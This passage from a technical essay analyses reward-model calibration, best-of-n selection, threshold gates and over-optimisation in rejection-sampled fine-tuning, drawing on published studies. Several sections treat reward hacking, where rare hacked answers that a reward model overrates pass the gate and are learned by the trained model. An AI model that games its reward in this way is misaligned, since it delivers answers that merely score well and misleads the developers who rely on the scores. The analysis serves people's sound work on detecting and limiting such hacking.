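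Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the labelled answers are independent. Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so if the 3,000 answers in the example came from 300 prompts with ten answers each, the true margin could be much wider than the formula gives. Labelling one random answer per prompt avoids this problem.

Kotte tested what happens when the assumption fails by setting a threshold on one dataset and using it on another of the same type. The error limit was 10%, and 40% to 84% of the outputs in the new datasets were wrong. In 14 of 16 trials, the error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the limit. An adaptive method that adjusts the threshold after each new result also failed in 14 of 16 trials, whatever its step size, although it had worked well when the data changed gradually.

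A stricter monitor, which accepts outputs only while the labels collected so far support the limit, had no violations in the same 16 trials. It needs a label for every output, including the rejected ones. Kotte proves that labels on accepted outputs alone can't provide such a guarantee if the data can change in any way. Using this monitor with a guard would mean paying people to judge the answers that the guard rejects.

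## What a calibrated gate guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

If a reward model is pointwise calibrated on the answers that a gate filters, the average true reward of the accepted answers equals their average score. A developer who accepts only scores of 0.8 or more can expect at least 80% of the training data to be acceptable. This guarantee depends on scores being accurate across the whole scale, and it applies to the accepted answers as a group, not to the answers to any one prompt.

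### Proof of the guarantee

Let R be the true reward of an answer and s its score, with E[R | s] = s for every s. For a threshold t,

E[R | s ≥ t] = E[ E[R | s] | s ≥ t ] = E[s | s ≥ t] ≥ t.

The first step groups the accepted answers by score and averages the group averages. This works because the gate depends only on the score, so knowing that an answer was accepted adds no information about its quality beyond s. The second step uses calibration, and the third holds because every accepted score is at least t.

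Suppose a gate with a threshold of 0.7 accepts 200 answers that score 0.7, 100 that score 0.8 and 50 that score 0.9. If the scores are calibrated, about 140, 80 and 45 of these answers are acceptable, respectively. That is about 265 out of 350, or 76%, which matches the average score of 0.76.

The two averages are equal for any gate whose decision depends only on the score, including one that accepts answers at random with a probability set by s. They can differ if the developer also selects on another feature, such as by keeping only the longest of the answers that pass. Long answers with a score of 0.8 may be worse than other answers with that score, and calibration on the whole group doesn't rule this out.

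### The optimizer's curse

A score can be unbiased, meaning that answers of a given quality get the right score on average (E[s | R] = R), and still overestimate the answers selected for scoring highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision maker always picks the option with the highest unbiased estimate, that option is worth less than its estimate on average. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

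*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of the general result. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The decision maker therefore overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as the best one. Which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the best option's average error is zero, and the chosen option's average error can't be negative.

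Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best option. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler fixed in their *Correction* (2007).

A threshold has a similar effect, which is worse when most candidates are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that lowers a system's true performance by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. The change looks like an improvement only 16% of the time, but in those cases the measurement is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high. Similarly, a bad answer passes a gate only when the reward model overrates it by a large margin.

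Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge and choose the option with the highest posterior mean, which is the average true value of options with that estimate. For a reward model, the posterior mean is E[R | raw score], so a pointwise calibrated score already includes the correction. Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get the necessary probability distributions. A developer with labelled answers doesn't need to assume any, because the share of acceptable answers at each score estimates the posterior mean directly.

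A score can't be both unbiased and calibrated unless it is free of error. Unbiased scores vary more than the true rewards because they are the true rewards plus noise, while calibrated scores vary less because each one is an average over answers of different quality.

### A Gaussian example

Suppose the true reward and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The raw score is their sum. It is unbiased, and its variance is 2, half of which comes from the true reward. An answer with a raw score of 3 therefore has an average true reward of 1.5, and in general

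E[R | raw score = r] = r/2.

The calibrated score is half the raw score. A gate that keeps the top 10% accepts answers with raw scores above 1.81. Their raw scores average 2.48, but their true rewards and calibrated scores both average 1.24.

| Share kept | Average raw score | Average calibrated score | Average true reward | True reward with an error-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
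| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

The stricter the gate, the more the raw score overstates the result. Calibration removes the overstatement, but the developer still trains on the same answers, because halving every score doesn't change how the answers rank. A more accurate reward model would change the selection. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the top 10% would have an average true reward of 1.57.

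The guarantee also implies little about individual answers. At the cut-off for the top 10%, the calibrated score is 0.91, but the true rewards of answers with that score have a standard deviation of 0.71. One in ten of these answers is worse than the average unfiltered answer.

### Best-of-n needs calibration within each prompt

A reward model can be calibrated over the whole pool and still be useless for best-of-n, which compares answers to the same prompt. In the invented example below, half the prompts are easy, half are hard, and each has the same number of answers.

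| Prompts | Score | Answers | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6 | 300 | 225 (75%) |
| Easy | 0.4 | 100 | 85 (85%) |
| Hard | 0.6 | 100 | 15 (15%) |
| Hard | 0.4 | 300 | 75 (25%) |
| All | 0.6 | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| All | 0.4 | 400 | 160 (40%) |

The last two rows show perfect pointwise calibration. A threshold of 0.5 accepts 400 answers, of which 60% are acceptable, as the scores predict. But answers that score 0.6 are acceptable less often than those that score 0.4, on both easy and hard prompts. The pooled rates match the scores only because most of the high scores belong to easy prompts.

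With a large n, best-of-n picks an answer that scores 0.6 for almost every prompt. It takes one answer per prompt, so it can't take more from the easy prompts. Only 45% of its choices are acceptable, which is the average of 75% and 15%. Random choice would give 50%.

What best-of-n requires is calibration within each prompt x:

E[R | s, x] = s, for every s and every x.

If this holds and the draws are independent, each answer's expected true reward, given all n scores, equals its own score. The winner's expected true reward is therefore the highest score, so the optimizer's curse doesn't arise, however large n is.

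Developers who use a fixed threshold need this stronger condition too, if they care about the trained model and not just the training data. In the example, 60% of the accepted answers are acceptable. But a model that learned perfectly from them would write only answers of the 0.6 type, to easy and hard prompts alike. If half of its users' prompts were easy and half were hard, 45% of its answers would be acceptable, compared with 50% before training.

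This gap between pooled and within-prompt accuracy also occurs in practice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and compared the scores with reference labels. The correlation was 0.47 when all answers were pooled but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over random choice. Most of the variation in both GPT-5's scores (74%) and the labels (81%) was between prompts, so the pooled correlation mostly reflected agreement about which prompts had good answers.

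Ties were another cause. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score in 67% of comparisons. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, it recovered 61% of the possible improvement on pairs, against 21% when it scored the same answers separately. These figures come from a general model judging answers from several systems. A trained reward model gives finer scores, so it would produce fewer ties, but it could still have the same weakness within prompts.

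### When the highest scores are mostly error

In the Gaussian example, a higher score always indicates a better answer. This depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens to a threshold gate in that case. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

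E[R | raw score ≥ t] → E[R] as t grows.

The strictest gates then accept answers that are no better on average than unfiltered ones. If the error's tail is instead lighter than every exponential (as a normal distribution's is) and the true reward has no upper bound, the average true reward of the accepted answers grows without limit as the gate gets stricter.

Answers that are either right (R = 1) or wrong (R = 0) show why the tail matters. A right answer with a raw score of 10 has an error of 9, and a wrong one has an error of 10. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with raw score r is right are

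(prior odds) · f(r − 1) / f(r),

where f is the probability density of the error. With a normal error, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as one of 10, so an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly right. The Student-t distribution looks much like the normal but has a heavy tail. With three degrees of freedom, it makes an error of 9 only 1.5 times as likely as one of 10, so the score gives little information about which it was.

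The table gives the probability that an answer is right if half of all answers are. The Laplace distribution, whose tail is exactly exponential, lies between the other two.

| Raw score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

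*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derived this three-way split for true rewards with an upper limit. As the score rises, the average true reward approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, a plateau if they are Laplace, and the overall average if they are heavy-tailed.

With the Student-t error, the probability peaks at 76% at a raw score of about 2.3 and then declines, so raising the threshold helps only up to a point.

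| Threshold | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 72% |
| 2 | 13% | 74% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 71% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 58% |

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't represent this curve, because their output never falls as the score rises. Isotonic regression would assign 74% to every score above about 1.7.

A developer who knew the true curve could restore the guarantee by giving the gate an upper limit as well as a lower one. To accept only answers with at least a 70% chance of being right, the gate would take raw scores from 1.3 to 4.5. Few answers score above 4.5, so the upper limit makes little difference to a lenient gate. It matters more for a strict gate, because the top-scoring 1.1% of answers are right 65% of the time, while the same share of answers taken from scores around 2.3 would be right 76% of the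 time.

For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues turn the same idea into a formula. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u of the scores for their prompt. The winner's percentile has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n has an average true reward of

∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u from 0 to 1.

Drawing more answers never lowers the true reward of the selected answer if Q never falls. If Q rises and then falls, that reward can also rise and then fall as the number of answers n grows, but it can't change direction more often than Q does. The formula uses only the ranks of the scores, so recalibrating the scores with an increasing function can't prevent the decline.

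Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One was the 7-billion-parameter Starling, whose scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

Dependent errors can do damage even if they are normal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution and the score has errors only for mediocre answers, those with a true reward between −1 and 1. These errors have a standard deviation of 2. Mediocre answers then fill the top of the scale, and the average true reward above the threshold approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but answers with a true reward near 1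 need the smallest errors to pass, so they come to dominate.)

The outcome is worse if the errors vary most for bad answers. Gui and colleagues proved that when errors are normally distributed with unequal spread, the highest scores eventually go to the answers whose errors vary most. In their simulations, this could make best-of-512 worse than a random pick. In one failing case, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

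The same paper tested 13 trained reward models on five tasks with verifiable answers, using public data from 2024. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was correct less often than the average answer. All six were on the same coding benchmark. So it seems that a calibration curve can fall below the average at the top, but that this is uncommon. Verifiable tasks can't show how common it is for essays or advice.

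### Rare hacks at the top of the scale

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are hacks, all of them unacceptable, and the reward model gives them the highest scores. If the gate accepts a share p of the answers, and p is at least 1%, all the hacks pass and make up 0.01/p of the accepted answers.

| Share kept | Hacks among accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% |

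Best-of-n selects a hack whenever at least one of the n draws is a hack. If each draw independently has a 1% chance of being a hack, this happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for n = 10 and 63% for n = 100.

A perfectly calibrated reward model couldn't have this fault. If every answer at the top of the scale is unacceptable, a calibrated model would score those answers 0. But developers can only measure calibration approximately, and the problem has little effect on the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE). The hacks make up 1% of all answers, and the gap between predicted and observed frequency can't exceed 1, so they add at most 0.01 to the ECE. Chance alone can add more than that on a small test.

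The ECE does limit how badly the selection guarantee can fail, but only in proportion to the acceptance rate. The accepted answers make up a share p of all answers, and their errors can't add up to more than the errors of all the answers together. So

|average score − average true reward| ≤ ECE / p,

where both averages are over the accepted answers and the ECE is the exact one, without bins in which errors could cancel. With an ECE of 0.01, the score can overstate quality by at most 2 percentage points if the gate keeps half the answers and by 10 points if it keeps a tenth. If it keeps one answer in a hundred, the limit is 100 points, which is no limit at all. A developer who keeps the top 1% and wants the average to be accurate to within 5 points would need an ECE of 0.0005 to be sure of it.

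*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar case for reinforcement learning. A model produces bad outputs with a small probability ε. The true reward is 0 for a good output and −1 for a bad one, but the judge gives good outputs 0 and bad outputs a positive reward γ. On samples from the model, the judge's mean squared error is only ε(1 + γ)², or 0.04 for ε = 1% and γ = 1. Optimising against the judge still moves the model towards the bad outputs, and with enough optimisation it produces almost nothing else.

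The same calculation applies to random acceptance, where a smaller β makes the gate stricter. With ε = 1% and γ = 1, bad outputs are e^(1/β) times as likely to pass as good ones. Bad outputs make up 2.7% of accepted outputs when β = 1, about half when β = 0.22, and more than 99% when β = 0.1. A random sample of labelled outputs would contain few bad ones, so finding rare hacks requires a different way of choosing what to label.

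### Why a threshold can't remove the hacks it accepts

A threshold keeps the relative probabilities of the answers it accepts, because it divides them all by the same acceptance rate p. For a good answer y and a hack h to the same prompt, this means

(π(h)/p) / (π(y)/p) = π(h)/π(y),

where π gives the old model's probabilities. A model trained perfectly on the accepted answers would keep this ratio too.

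Both answers have nonetheless become more common. In the rare-hack example with the top 10% kept, the old model wrote a hack 1% of the time, and the new one would do so 10% of the time. Hacks make up 10% of the answers that pass the gate both before and after training.

A calibrated score limits the share of accepted answers that are unacceptable, but doesn't reduce it to zero. If the scores are calibrated, 10% of the answers that score 0.9 are unacceptable, and no rule based only on the score can tell them from the other 90%. To lower the share, the developer can raise the threshold, provided that the scores are still calibrated above the new threshold, or use information that the score doesn't contain.

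*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses the same result as a baseline for reinforcement learning with an imperfect pass-or-fail check. At the optimum of the usual objective with a KL penalty, the share of hacks among passing answers to each prompt is the same as in the original model. The share over all prompts can still change, because training raises the pass rate more on some prompts than on others. In the example with easy and hard prompts, 40% of the accepted answers were unacceptable, but a model trained on them would give unacceptable answers 55% of the time.

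Real training also departs from this baseline within a prompt, because the model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt. Li and colleagues trained a very small language model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, these hacks made up 12.8% of the passing answers. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, reinforcement learning reduced the share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0%, a change small enough to be chance. At three times the learning rate, however, it rose by 60 percentage points.

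Part of the reduction came from problems where the checker rejected the wrong answer, since reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of rejected answers. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning gives those answers no weight, so it probably protects less. If a reward model overrates answers with the same fault, such as a confident tone, on many prompts, the accepted answers would teach the fine-tuned model that fault.

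## Over-optimisation in one round of selection

Researchers find when over-optimisation begins by making selection stricter step by step and plotting the true reward, which often rises to a peak and then falls.

A better reward model or selection rule can move the peak of this curve later, which lets the developer select more strictly before quality drops but doesn't by itself make the selected answers better. It can also raise the peak, which makes the best attainable training data better. If it keeps the true reward from ever falling, the developer doesn't need to know where the peak is.

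### The best-of-n law

Most later experiments follow the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on 90% of these labels. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote n answers to each prompt, the proxy picked the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer. They did not train the language model on the selected answers, so these results concern selection alone.

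Let d be the square root of the KL divergence that best-of-n causes. The gold reward, measured from the average of unselected answers, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial rate at which the reward rises, and β determines how soon the proxy's errors outweigh that gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the results well.

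The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the location of the peak, as the maximum score.) At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the gain is zero.

One prompt in the study asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Of 100, it was a description of a tornado. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores are this erratic on single prompts, and the smooth law appears only in averages over many prompts.

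Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which makes the peak later and higher if α stays the same. More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing, while one pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

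In the study, the gold model always labelled the higher-scoring answer as the winner, even if the two scores were almost equal, so the proxies' probabilities were miscalibrated. Gao and colleagues corrected this after the experiments by rescaling each proxy's scores, and noted that the correction had no effect on best-of-n.

They attribute the two terms of the law to different errors. Random noise in the scores makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, which lowers α. But if the noise is independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier example, it can't make the true reward fall. They expect the decline to come mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Calibration on ordinary answers corrects the scores for noise but provides little information about these unusual answers.

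In separate experiments, they trained the language model by reinforcement learning against the same proxies. The gold reward followed d(α − β ln d) and also peaked and then declined. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

### From a peak to an acceptance rate

A gate with a fixed threshold and acceptance rate p causes a divergence of −ln p. Setting this equal to the divergence at the best-of-n peak gives a rough estimate of the strictest useful gate:

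p = exp(−α²/(4β²)).

The table shows the result for three invented reward models, all with α = 1.

| β | KL divergence at the peak | n at the peak | Acceptance rate with the same divergence | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.56 nats | 12 | 21% | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 nats | 147 | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 6.25 nats | 1,407 | 0.2% | 1.25 |

A modest improvement in β allows far stricter selection but raises the reward much less. The curve is also flat near its peak, so going half the distance d to the peak, or a quarter of the KL divergence, gives 75% of the maximum gain. For the second reward model, this means accepting 37% of the answers instead of 1.8%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses little by choosing a lenient gate.

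The conversion is only an approximation, because two methods can cause the same divergence and select different answers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and they warn against using KL to compare methods. Best-of-147 and a threshold that accepts the top 1.8% of answers also cause about the same divergence. But if the top 0.1% of answers by score are hacks, hacks make up 14% of the answers that best-of-147 selects and 5% of those that pass the threshold. The conversion also assumes that fine-tuning reproduces the accepted answers perfectly.

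### Errors confined to the highest scores

A reward model can cause over-optimisation even if it ranks almost all answers correctly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and used a reward model's scores as the true reward. They built proxies that matched the true reward except in the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of answers, whose order they reversed.

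They measured how often the selected summary had a true reward at least 10% higher than a random one. As n grew, this rate first rose and then fell, although the average proxy reward kept rising. Khalaf and colleagues call the value of n at the peak the hacking threshold. Again, they did no training after the selection.

If a proxy ranks answers correctly except that it reverses the order of the best ones, the fault is hard to detect because the proxy misorders only pairs in which both answers are in the reversed group.

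| Reversed answers | Random pairs ranked correctly | n at the peak | Average true percentile at the peak | Limit for very large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 96% | about 12 | 85 | 80 |
| Top 10% | 99% | about 25 | 93 | 90 |
| Top 5% | 99.75% | about 50 | 96 | 95 |

With fewer misranked answers, the peak is higher and comes at a larger n, but quality still declines after it. The decline here is mild because the misranked answers are all good. When n is very large, best-of-n picks the worst of the top 5%, which still beats 95% of all answers. The decline would be much larger if the reward model gave its top scores to poor answers.

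### Stopping at the peak

A developer who can measure the true reward on a sample of answers can locate the hacking threshold and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, converts the proxy scores into percentiles u between 0 and 1, takes the true reward r(u) at each percentile, and searches for the n at which

∫ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u from 0 to 1.

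The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n), which is about the 90th percentile at n = 10, and negative below it. Increasing n slightly moves probability from answers below this percentile to answers above it. At the best n, this shift no longer changes the average true reward.

They tried the same idea with two variants of best-of-n. In Best-of-Poisson, the number of draws is 1 plus a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The winner's percentile u has the density (μu + 1) · e^(μ(u − 1)). For a given average proxy reward (in percentiles), the divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum possible. This bound applies only to the proxy reward, so Best-of-Poisson still declines past its peak, as best-of-n does.

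Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). In the earlier example with six honest thank-you notes and an overrated flattering one, best-of-7 always picks the flattering note, while soft best-of-7 with λ = 1 picks it 39% of the time. With the top 5% of answers reversed, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more expected true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50.

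For best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, hedging helps the developer find the peak in true reward but does not move it. With soft best-of-n, a suitable λ also kept the true reward almost level after it reached the same peak, even as n grew.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested proxies with natural errors. They trained reward models of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, some with 25% label noise, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. A larger reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward. Over-optimisation was worse with label noise and with less data. Shen and colleagues found that swapping 30% of the labels lowered the ECE. Label noise may therefore improve a calibration score while worsening over-optimisation, although neither study measured both.

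With some of these proxies, the true reward fell as soon as selection began, so picking at random was best. With others, the true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n.

The paper's theorem that the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point, whatever the true reward is, is too strong as stated. Suppose answers are good if their reward-model scores lie between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or in the top millionth, and worthless otherwise. The chance of selecting a good answer is then 10% at n = 1, 93% at n = 30, 3% at n = 30,000 and almost 100% at n = 100 million. The number of turning points depends on the shape of the quality curve, as the formula from Gui and colleagues implies. A search that finds one peak may therefore miss a better one, though rarely at an n that is practical for a developer.

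### Better ranking of the best answers

Hedging limits the damage from the reward model's errors without correcting them. In *Chasing the Tail*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried instead to remove errors among the highest-scoring answers. They consider these errors the main cause of over-optimisation.

Their argument starts from the solution to the standard reinforcement learning objective. If scores are percentiles u between 0 and 1 and the KL penalty has weight k, this solution multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(u/k). The average true reward is then

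∫ Q(u) · e^(u/k) du / ∫ e^(u/k) du,

where Q(u) is the average true reward at proxy percentile u. With k = 0.1, the top tenth of answers gets 63% of the total weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%. Errors in the bottom half hardly matter. In the paper's calculations, a proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence, while one that reversed the top did well at first and then got worse.

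Best-of-n also favours the highest scores, so the same argument applies. It applies less to a fixed threshold, which treats all accepted answers alike. Scoring errors then matter only when they put an answer on the wrong side of the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the single learned score with a rubric to rank strong answers better. Each prompt had its own rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller model checked each answer against them. An answer's score was the weighted share of criteria it met. GPT-4.1 then compared two strong answers and revised the rubric to separate them. In one medical example, two answers with the correct diagnosis both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric also required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

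These results are for a trained model, although it was trained by reinforcement learning and not by fine-tuning on accepted samples. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The first two columns of figures below are for medical prompts, and HealthBench is a medical benchmark with rubrics from experts. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of stronger or weaker answers to 1,000 training prompts.

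| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement, stronger answers | Agreement, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
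| Refined with four diverse pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Ties counted as errors, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean a rubric did worse than guessing. Agreement on stronger answers rose with the win rate, except in the last row, where the drop in agreement is small enough to be due to chance.

When training ran longer, the models trained with the initial rubrics or a single refinement peaked early and then quickly got worse. With repeated refinement on diverse answers, performance peaked later and higher, but it still declined in the end.

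An ordinary reward model trained on the language model's own answers gave a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304. Adding the same number of answers from a stronger model to its training data raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score almost unchanged at 0.303. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra data trained the reward model to favour superficial features that the judge also favours. The same concern applies to the rubrics' win rates, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The HealthBench gains are better evidence because that benchmark has its own criteria.

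### Selection that doesn't tighten with more draws

With best-of-n, drawing more answers always makes selection stricter. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses the harm this can do. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as probable as before, including rare answers that the reward model misjudges. If the reward model's mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers is ε², the average error on the selected answers can be as large as about √(n · ε²). For a reward between 0 and 1 and ε² = 0.0001, this bound is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 10,000, where it no longer guarantees anything. The paper proves that in some cases the loss grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

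Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, separates the number of draws from the strictness of selection. It accepts an answer with score r at random, with probability

(r − λ)/(r_max − λ) if r is above a cut-off λ, and 0 otherwise,

where r_max is the highest possible score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.8, an answer with a score of 0.85 passes 25% of the time, one with 0.95 passes 75% of the time, and the overall acceptance rate is 10%. The developer sets the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model, and the method calculates λ from this penalty and a sample of scores. A stronger penalty lowers λ.

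More draws now only make it more likely that some answer passes. Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed penalty the expected true reward never drops below a certain floor, however large n becomes, though it can still decline if it starts above that floor. The guarantee doesn't cover weakening the penalty, which raises λ and makes selection stricter. A gate with a fixed threshold has a similar property, because extra draws supply more accepted answers of the same average quality. Over-optimisation returns if the developer uses the extra draws to raise the threshold.

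The experiments test selection alone. The researchers compared the two methods using 8,192 draws per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, relative to a single draw.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | +0.9 | −5.6 | +4.2 | −12.1 |
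| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +5.6 | +4.1 | +25.4 | +22.5 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.0 | +12.1 | +57.3 | +58.3 |
| ARMO-RM, 8 billion | +12.4 | +13.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n did worse than a single random answer. Pessimism prevented this, and its accuracy rose and then levelled off as n grew. With the strongest reward model, Mistral-7B missed a good part of the possible gain when pessimism was used. The comparison favours pessimism because the researchers picked the best penalty for it but not the best n for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues report that the two methods perform similarly when n is well chosen.

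### A threshold and best-of-n at equal divergence

None of these papers compares a fixed threshold with best-of-n at equal KL divergence. Huang and colleagues come closest, but they hold the number of draws equal instead, and their gate isn't a plain threshold.

A simple example from Khalaf and colleagues lets us do the calculation by hand. The true reward at proxy percentile u is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. It rises until the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the 100th. Applying a threshold to this curve gives these average true rewards.

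| KL divergence | Best-of-n | True reward | Threshold | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 nats | n = 4 | 0.50 | Top 53% | 0.35 |
| 1.40 nats | n = 10 | 0.67 | Top 25% | 0.68 |
| 2.43 nats | n = 30 | 0.56 | Top 8.8% | 0.75 |
| 3.62 nats | n = 100 | 0.27 | Top 2.7% | 0.37 |

Best-of-n does better than the threshold when selection is mild and worse when it is strict. Best-of-n peaks at 0.68, with n = 12 or 13. The threshold peaks at 0.80 under stricter selection, with 13.5% of answers accepted (2.0 nats). Both decline after their peaks. The threshold does better because it chooses evenly from the accepted range, whereas best-of-n concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, where this reward model is wrong.

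Which method selects better answers depends on the shape of the curve. If the proxy reverses the order of only the top 5% of answers, best-of-51 selects answers with an average true percentile of 96.3, and a threshold with the same divergence gives 97.4. If the proxy ranks every answer correctly, best-of-51 does slightly better than the threshold, at 98.1 compared with 97.4.

A developer can test for over-optimisation by having people judge answers near the cut-off and a random sample of all accepted answers to the same prompts. If the answers at the cut-off are worse than the average accepted answer, a slightly stricter gate raises the average. If they are better, the gate is already too strict. The two are equally good at the threshold where the average true reward of accepted answers peaks. In the example, both have a true reward of 0.80 at that threshold.

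## What happens over repeated rounds

Developers often repeat rejection-sampled fine-tuning, drawing each new batch of answers from the model they have just trained. In theory, a fixed threshold has its full effect in the first round. A gate that compares answers, such as best-of-n, becomes stricter each round.

### Fixed and relative gates

Suppose again that training is perfect. After one round with a fixed threshold and acceptance rate p, the model writes only passing answers, so the gate accepts everything in the second round and further training leaves the model unchanged. The KL divergence from the original model stays at −ln p in all later rounds.

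A gate that accepts the top share p of the current model's answers rejects the remaining 1 − p in every round. After K rounds, only the top p^K of the original model's answers remain, and the divergence from the original model has grown to −K ln p.

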